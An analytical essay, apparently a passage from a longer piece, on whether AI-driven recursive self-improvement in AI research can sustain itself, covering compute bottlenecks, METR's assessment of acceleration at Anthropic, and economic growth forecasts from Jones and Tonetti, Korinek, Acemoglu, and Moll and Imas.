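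Chollet replied in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that we already know how self-improving systems behave, because science is one. Its discoveries produce better instruments and computers, which help scientists make more discoveries. Yet he judged that scientific progress had been roughly linear while the number of scientists grew exponentially. He gave several reasons, including that discoveries get harder, large fields are difficult to coordinate, and newcomers have more to learn.

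Chollet's reasons fit the formula well, since harder discoveries mean a higher β and poor coordination means a lower λ. But neither writer had figures for AI, and both analogies are loose. Natural selection didn't get better at designing brains as brains improved, so its record is evidence about β, the difficulty of finding improvements, but not about λ. Scientific results make the next scientists only somewhat more productive, whereas better software directly adds AI researchers. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the unit. For example, the number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially, which is linear growth in the number of doublings.

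Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) turn the question into a growth model with several kinds of research that feed one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies that result to AI companies. Better software gives better AI, which finds better software. Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Growth accelerates if the strengths of these loops add up to more than 1. With a software loop of strength 0.6 alone, growth would slow down, but it could keep accelerating if the other loops contributed 0.5. The loops through revenue are slower, partly because companies have to build data centers.

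### Whether experiments must grow with the models

The exponent of −0.1 assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can test an idea on a small model, a more efficient training method lets them run more tests on the same chips. The number of experiments then rises with S, and the exponent returns to 0.2. If they have to test it on a model nearly as large as the latest ones, the number of experiments depends on how fast chips accumulate compared with how fast models grow.

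In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute, σ was about 2.6, which makes the two substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments that compute could run at the scale of the latest models, σ was about zero, which makes them strong complements.

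The results differ because models grew along with laboratories' compute. If a laboratory's compute and the compute needed to train the largest models both rise a hundredfold while its staff stays the same size, it has a hundred times as much compute per researcher but can run no more large experiments per researcher.

The choice between these measures greatly affects the result. Suppose thinking and experiments start with equal weight, and thinking rises tenfold while experiments stay fixed. Research effort rises 4.6 times if σ is 2.6, 3.2 times if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is zero. If σ is below 1, thinking's weight also shrinks as thinking becomes plentiful, as the pilots' cost share did. In the illustrative example, the exponent would then fall from −0.1 toward −0.4.

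Some evidence supports the view that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others (2025), who found that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If many improvements only work on large models, software can't get far ahead of hardware. But developers may have found large-scale improvements because they expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that would suit them. If chips stopped accumulating, developers would have a reason to look for different methods.

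Compute is only one possible bottleneck. AI may lack the "taste" to choose good research directions, in which case people would remain essential. High-quality training data may run out. Different parts of the software also have to improve together. If two processes each account for half of a model's compute use, and AI reduces one of them to zero, the total only halves. Some parts have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves what it's good at and progress then slows until the other parts improve.

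### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the present strength of the software loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three factors:

λ ÷ β × (how much better AI adds to research effort) × (how much better software adds to AI's ability) > 1

In the illustration, λ ÷ β is 1.5. The other two factors multiply to 1 if AI does everything and to 0.5 if experiments have half the weight, so the product of all three is 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

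The estimate for real AI companies assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes λ ÷ β equal to 1. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

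They then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop requires.

The estimate is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say. The fourfold gain is very likely too high, and speeding up engineers raises total research effort by less than the speedup itself, since effort also includes compute. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17% a point, above the threshold.

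The threshold also depends on how fast software has been improving. Gundlach's figure of 2.5 times a year raises it to about 18%. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when the whole development process is included, which would lower it to about 7%. The 9% would then exceed the threshold, unless research effort has also been growing faster than the calculation assumes.

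The technology writer Ramez Naam is more skeptical, concluding in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that maintaining the present pace already takes exponentially more resources and may itself require better AI. Much of the gap between his conclusion and a loop at half strength could come from the productivity figure. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a shortfall of five to ten times corresponds to a true productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a gain of four times. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, so the range implied by Naam's estimate isn't extreme.

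### What Anthropic's records show

Amodei no longer treats AI's contribution to AI research as modest. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he expected AI to help build better AI but thought the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine", because intelligence has diminishing returns. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. The two statements are compatible if the limits he described in 2024 haven't taken hold yet. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

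Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of its marginal return in any case, as it was at the software company that He and colleagues studied. A laboratory could give AI a quarter of its projects and progress no faster if those projects were all waiting for the same chips.

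A more relevant measure is how fast the models improve. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in August it didn't believe its models had reached this point. In September it still found no sustained twofold acceleration, although thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

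Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October, which led to the finding that Hanson discusses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

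Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. He agrees AI is speeding up the company's research but says it's hard to know by how much.

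The public evidence is mixed. Naam wrote in September that he saw no signs of acceleration. thezvi concedes that, based on released models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration became clear when METR added three stronger models that Anthropic hadn't released.

### Other explanations for the doubling

Overcoming Bias lists several other interpretations of METR's result. The acceleration could be a one-time jump, developers could be tuning their models to the tests, or the tests could be saturating. Companies could also have moved training compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a laboratory can change how it uses its chips without buying them any faster. METR also warns that the index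 covers tasks that are easy to check, that it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The formula can be used to roughly test whether a one-time jump explains faster progress. Suppose research effort suddenly triples and then returns to its old growth rate. With λ = 0.6, the pace of progress about doubles at first. If β = 0.4 and efficiency had been tripling every year, the pace then falls to about 1.5 times the old rate after one year and 1.3 times after two, because the remaining improvements get harder to find. A pace that stays near double for a whole year is therefore mild evidence against a single jump. According to Rodriguez, METR similarly judged that a hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

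Employees' estimates are much higher than the measured speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They could still be compatible with a compute bottleneck. If thinking has half the weight in research and λ is 0.6, a twelvefold gain in thinking speeds up progress by a factor of 12^0.3, or about 2.1. This matches METR's figure, though possibly by coincidence.

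Code output gives another indirect estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is questionable because lines of code rose far more than releases in Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers. Some of his colleagues at METR also disagree with his model.

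METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

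On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, Anthropic says that this model probably hasn't met it. None of these findings shows that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic added staff and chips throughout the year, and progress can double while still depending on such additions. The condition λ > β describes what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing.

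### The measurement that would settle it

When software improves at a steady rate, R^λ and S^β must be growing equally fast, so

λ ÷ β = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

λ therefore exceeds β exactly when efficiency has been growing faster than research effort. AI companies have both numbers. To measure efficiency, they would have to publish how much compute they used to train each model since 2024, along with a consistent measure of its ability. OpenAI has made a start on the second part by publishing its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, according to thezvi, in *AI #197*.

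Growth in research effort is the geometric average of growth in staff, experimental compute and compute for AI researchers, weighted by spending. Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff, which doubles every year, 50% on experimental compute, which triples, and 20% on compute for AI researchers, which grows tenfold. Its research effort then grows about 3.4-fold a year. If its software efficiency only triples, λ is a little below β, and the loop would gradually slow down once the number of chips stopped growing, even without any bottleneck.

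Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which makes the figure more important now. Such sudden growth also breaks the assumption of steady progress, so companies would get a more reliable ratio by using data from the years before coding agents. They would then have to assume that the exponents stay the same when AI does the research.

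Even if λ is clearly above β, the effect of scarce compute is still unknown. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, possibly with AI agents in place of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A company could also test the combined exponent directly by giving each new generation of models the same chips and having it improve the training software from where the last generation stopped. The models would have to do all the research, because human contributions would hide what the models add. If each generation makes faster percentage gains than the one before, the loop sustains itself on fixed hardware. With the illustrative exponents, one doubling of efficiency would change the pace by only +15% or −7%,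 which a company could easily mistake for noise. After ten doublings, the pace would be four times as fast or half as fast.

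## Turning the estimates into a growth forecast

The loop in AI research runs through software. The whole economy has a slower loop, in which part of output pays for research and research improves the machines that produce the output. Jones and Tonetti built a growth model around this slower loop, treating AI as capital that new ideas improve and setting σ among tasks at 0.3. They simulated it forward from 2020 with two sets of numbers.

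### One model, two histories

In the model, society spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which adds to the stock of ideas. The productivity of machines rises as a power of that stock, with an exponent of 4.13 in one simulation and 9.96 in the other. The stock grows by 1% a year at first, so machines improve by about 4% a year in the first simulation and 10% in the second. People's productivity grows by 0.5% a year in both simulations, a rate that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people at more tasks.

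The lower exponent matches American private business since 1950, and the higher one matches the computer industry. The second simulation therefore shows what would happen if machines everywhere improved as fast as computers have.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
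| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Long run | Growth slowly approaches 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

A gain of 13% over 40 years adds only about 0.3 points a year to growth. In the other column, income becomes infinite in the model, but as with the software loop, something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would run short first.

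Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the loop in one number, Φ, the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, each round of the loop is weaker than the last, and growth settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. A rough version of the formula shows where the difference comes from:

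Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

Total output grows by 3% a year, and the automation rate is the first row of the table above. Changing only σ gives these values of Φ:

| σ | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 strengthens the loop as much as using the history of computers instead of that of private business. Both values are within the range of published estimates for capital and labor. The comparison is rough, because a model with a different σ would need other changes to match past growth.

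Two features of the simulations have little to do with AI. To match history, Jones and Tonetti need an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6% a year, which they assume slowly fades to zero. Some of the acceleration in the private business simulation therefore comes from this fading. The computer simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are too early even if the rest is right.

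### Why permanent human tasks matter so late

Jones and Tonetti reran each simulation assuming that people must always do 3% of tasks. In the private business case, the growth path looks the same for the next 75 years. People did about 19% of tasks in 2023, and machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, people's share would take about 110 years to fall to 3%. Until the share gets close to 3%, growth is limited mostly by tasks that machines will eventually do, so it makes little difference whether people must always do a few others.

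At the computer industry's rate of 4%, people's share reaches 3% after about 46 years, or sooner if automation speeds up. The permanent tasks then make a large difference to the forecast because they prevent the explosion. Whether some tasks will always need a person therefore matters to a forecaster who expects fast automation, but hardly matters before 2100 to one who expects the historical pace.

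### How the figures have changed

The paper is still a draft, and its estimates have changed. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the private business gain at 19% in 2060. Their March draft lowered it to 13%, and the slides Jones presented in May show 15%. In the computer case, projected growth in 2040 rose from 9.6% in March to 13% in May.

The main empirical change was in the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people. It fell from at least five percentage points a year in the January draft to at least three in March. Φ for private business was also above 1 in January, so growth eventually exploded, but it was just below 1 by March. That small change in Φ makes little difference to income in 2060 but determines whether growth eventually explodes, so the paper is a much better guide to the next few decades than to the long run.

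The January draft called ChatGPT's estimates of past automation the "weak link" in its results. σ may have changed too. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which discusses the 13% figure, gives the elasticity as 0.2. Anyone quoting the simulations should give the draft's date and the σ used.

### Forecasts built from shares of tasks

Other economists skip the loop and multiply a few shares. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate uses

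productivity gain ≈ share of tasks AI affects × average saving on those tasks

With 4.6% of tasks and a saving of 14.4%, the gain is about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. Neither forecast depends much on σ, which has little effect when changes are small. The difference comes from their assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save.

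Korinek and colleagues use the same kind of multiplication for much larger changes. They multiply the share of people's work that AI could do by the share of that work for which anyone uses it, and then by the gain on each task. The results for 2030 are:

| Scenario | Work AI could do | Share of it done with AI | All work done with AI | Cost saving on that work | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
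| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 26% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 36% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 55% | +32% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they aren't predictions. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment would be nearly 12% in the extreme scenario and 4.6% in the substantial one.

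In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32%, but productivity rises by only about 14%. Much of the rest comes from extra capital, so the forecast depends on how strongly investors respond to higher returns. Korinek and colleagues assume a strong response because companies can finance computing on world markets and build it within a year or two. According to The State of AI, halving that response cuts the GDP gain to 21%.

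Faster research adds less than 1% to labor productivity in every scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the model, acknowledges that more than one reviewer thought this estimate understated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

Benjamin Jones's 2025 work on bottlenecks in research gives a reason to expect a modest effect from ideas. Suppose AI could do unlimited amounts of the researchers' work, which accounts for about two thirds of research spending, while laboratories stayed the same. Under the cap formula with σ = 0.5, research output would triple. With λ ÷ β at one third, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 44% larger than otherwise. Spread over decades, this big gain would add perhaps a percentage point a year to growth. A much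 larger effect would require AI to make experiments cheaper as well, or to improve itself as AI companies hope.

### Moll and Imas against double-digit growth

Many people in the AI industry expect far more. Moll and Imas quote Amodei, who said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year. They also quote the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote of growth of 30% a year or more, and an Anthropic researcher who advises planning for years in which the economy doubles.

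One suggested method is to start with a predicted level of income and work back to the growth rate it implies. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting average growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth started at today's 2% and rose steadily, it would have to pass 7% by the end of the 15 years to double incomes.

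Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep exploding, and they accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. But they say it requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value.
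5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

Assumption 2 fails when σ is low, because spending then shifts to whatever is still expensive.

The list makes double-digit growth look a little less likely than it is, because not every item is necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's model produces growth above 30% without any technological progress, so it doesn't need assumption 5. A single cyberattack would lower the level of output once, and only repeated or growing damage would hold down growth for years. The assumptions are also linked, since AI good enough to automate research would probably spread faster elsewhere, so multiplying their five probabilities would give too low a figure. Assumptions 1 and 2 are the strongest part of the argument, because nearly every model needs them to produce explosive growth.

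For the next 10 to 15 years, Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast. They have also bet money, on Moll's website, that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet tests only the most extreme predictions, because they would win even if growth reached 12%, which would refute their baseline and support Amodei. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario would put growth very close to 15%.

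### If machines soon do the human tasks

The best reply to Moll and Imas is to accept their reasoning but dispute how long people will remain the bottleneck. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. In that forecast, software is no longer the main obstacle to the robots, and what remains is mostly ordinary hardware engineering and the cost of training. On this view, the only thing wrong with Jones and Tonetti's model is its automation rate.

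Jones's favorite counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading slowly more than 20 years after robot cars finished a desert race in 2005. But those cars used systems built for a single purpose, and more general AI may adapt to new jobs faster. The example is good evidence of how long the last few percent of reliability can take, but it is a weaker guide to how quickly future AI systems will spread.

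Even full automation doesn't guarantee 30% growth. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gives the growth rate of an economy in which machines do everything, including building more machines:

growth = saving rate × yearly output per dollar of machines − depreciation

If a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, society saves 20% of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year, growth is 5%. For growth to reach 30% at the same saving rate, each dollar of machines would have to produce $1.75 a year. Saving 40% would lower the requirement to about 88 cents.

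Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast of high growth depends on cheap AI workers. If a $15,000 AI worker could do a job worth $60,000 a year, each dollar spent on it would produce $4 a year, at least until other inputs ran short. A forum post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a robot economy using current production methods could at best double its output in six to ten months, if factories ran almost nonstop. Land, energy and materials could all keep growth well below that limit.

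The reply therefore needs robots that can do most physical work and are also cheap compared with what they produce.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Unit of intelligence | AI's role | σ | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Share of tasks made cheaper | Tool or machine for existing tasks | Hardly matters | 10 years | Under 0.1 points a year added to productivity growth |
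| Aghion and Bunel | Share of tasks made cheaper | Tool or machine for existing tasks | Hardly matters | 10 years | 0.7 points a year added to productivity growth |
| Korinek and colleagues | Share of work done with AI, and gain per task | Capital, or help for workers | 0.5 | To 2030 | GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | Machines' productivity at each task | Capital, improved by ideas | 0.3 | To 2075 | Growth of 2.5% a year |
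| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Machines' productivity at each task | Capital, improved by ideas | 0.3 | To 2040 | Growth of 9.6% a year |
| Benjamin Jones | Machines' productivity at research tasks | Capital used in research | Below 1 | Varies | Faster research, limited by bottlenecks |
| Moll and Imas | None given | Capital that replaces labor | No number given | 10 to 15 years | Baseline of 4 to 5% a year |
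| Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and interviews | Millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed | Workers | No number given | No date given | 10 to 15% a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Human-equivalent workers | Labor that savings can buy | 1 between labor and capital | Once AI can do every job | Above 30% a year |
| Bayesian Investor | General-purpose robots | Replacement for human labor | Stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck | To 2040 | At least 30% a year |

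Low forecasts mostly come from assuming a small share of tasks or a short period, and middling forecasts mostly come from assuming a low σ. All the forecasts of 30% or more assume that machines can replace people in nearly every task.

### Finding a hidden σ

Every growth forecast assumes a value for σ, the elasticity of substitution, even if it doesn't state one. A forecast that holds cost shares constant assumes that σ is 1. If AI makes a third of the economy ten times as productive, that assumption raises output to 2.15 times its original level, while a σ of 0.3 raises it to only 1.19 times. A forecast that adds AI workers to human workers assumes that the two are perfect substitutes at every job.

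When a forecast gives only a growth rate, we can use the cap formula to find the σ it requires. Ten years of 10 to 15% growth would leave income 2.1 to 3.3 times as high as ten years of 2% growth. Suppose all of that gain came from unlimited cognitive work with a cost share of one third. Then σ would have to be between 0.65 and 0.75 if nobody moved to the remaining jobs, and between 0.46 and 0.66 if everybody did. At σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would give average growth over the decade of 3.8% a year if nobody moved and 8.1% if everybody did.

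This calculation leaves out new capital and robots, both of which would lower the σ needed to reach Amodei's figure. He also expects AI to direct work in the physical world, so he need not accept that the supply of everything else is fixed. A defender of his forecast should say whether a higher σ, more capital, or robots would make up the difference.

### What GDP misses

GDP can also be the wrong measure of what intelligence is worth. It counts goods and services at roughly their market price, so it can miss much of the value of something cheap. Economists often value avoiding one death at about $10 million, from which Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000. If AI helped invent a $200 pill that removed such a risk, GDP would record little more than the $200. Korinek and colleagues leave out the value of using AI at home, for example to help a child with homework,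 because most of it lies outside GDP.

GDP also counts spending to replace equipment that wears out or goes out of date. If companies have to replace their AI chips every few years, part of the measured growth only keeps the stock of chips from shrinking and isn't available for anything else.

GDP also doesn't show who gets the income. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but labor's share falls from 60% to 45%, so total labor income is about the same as it would have been. Pay for knowledge workers ends up more than 10% lower, while pay in other occupations is about a third higher.
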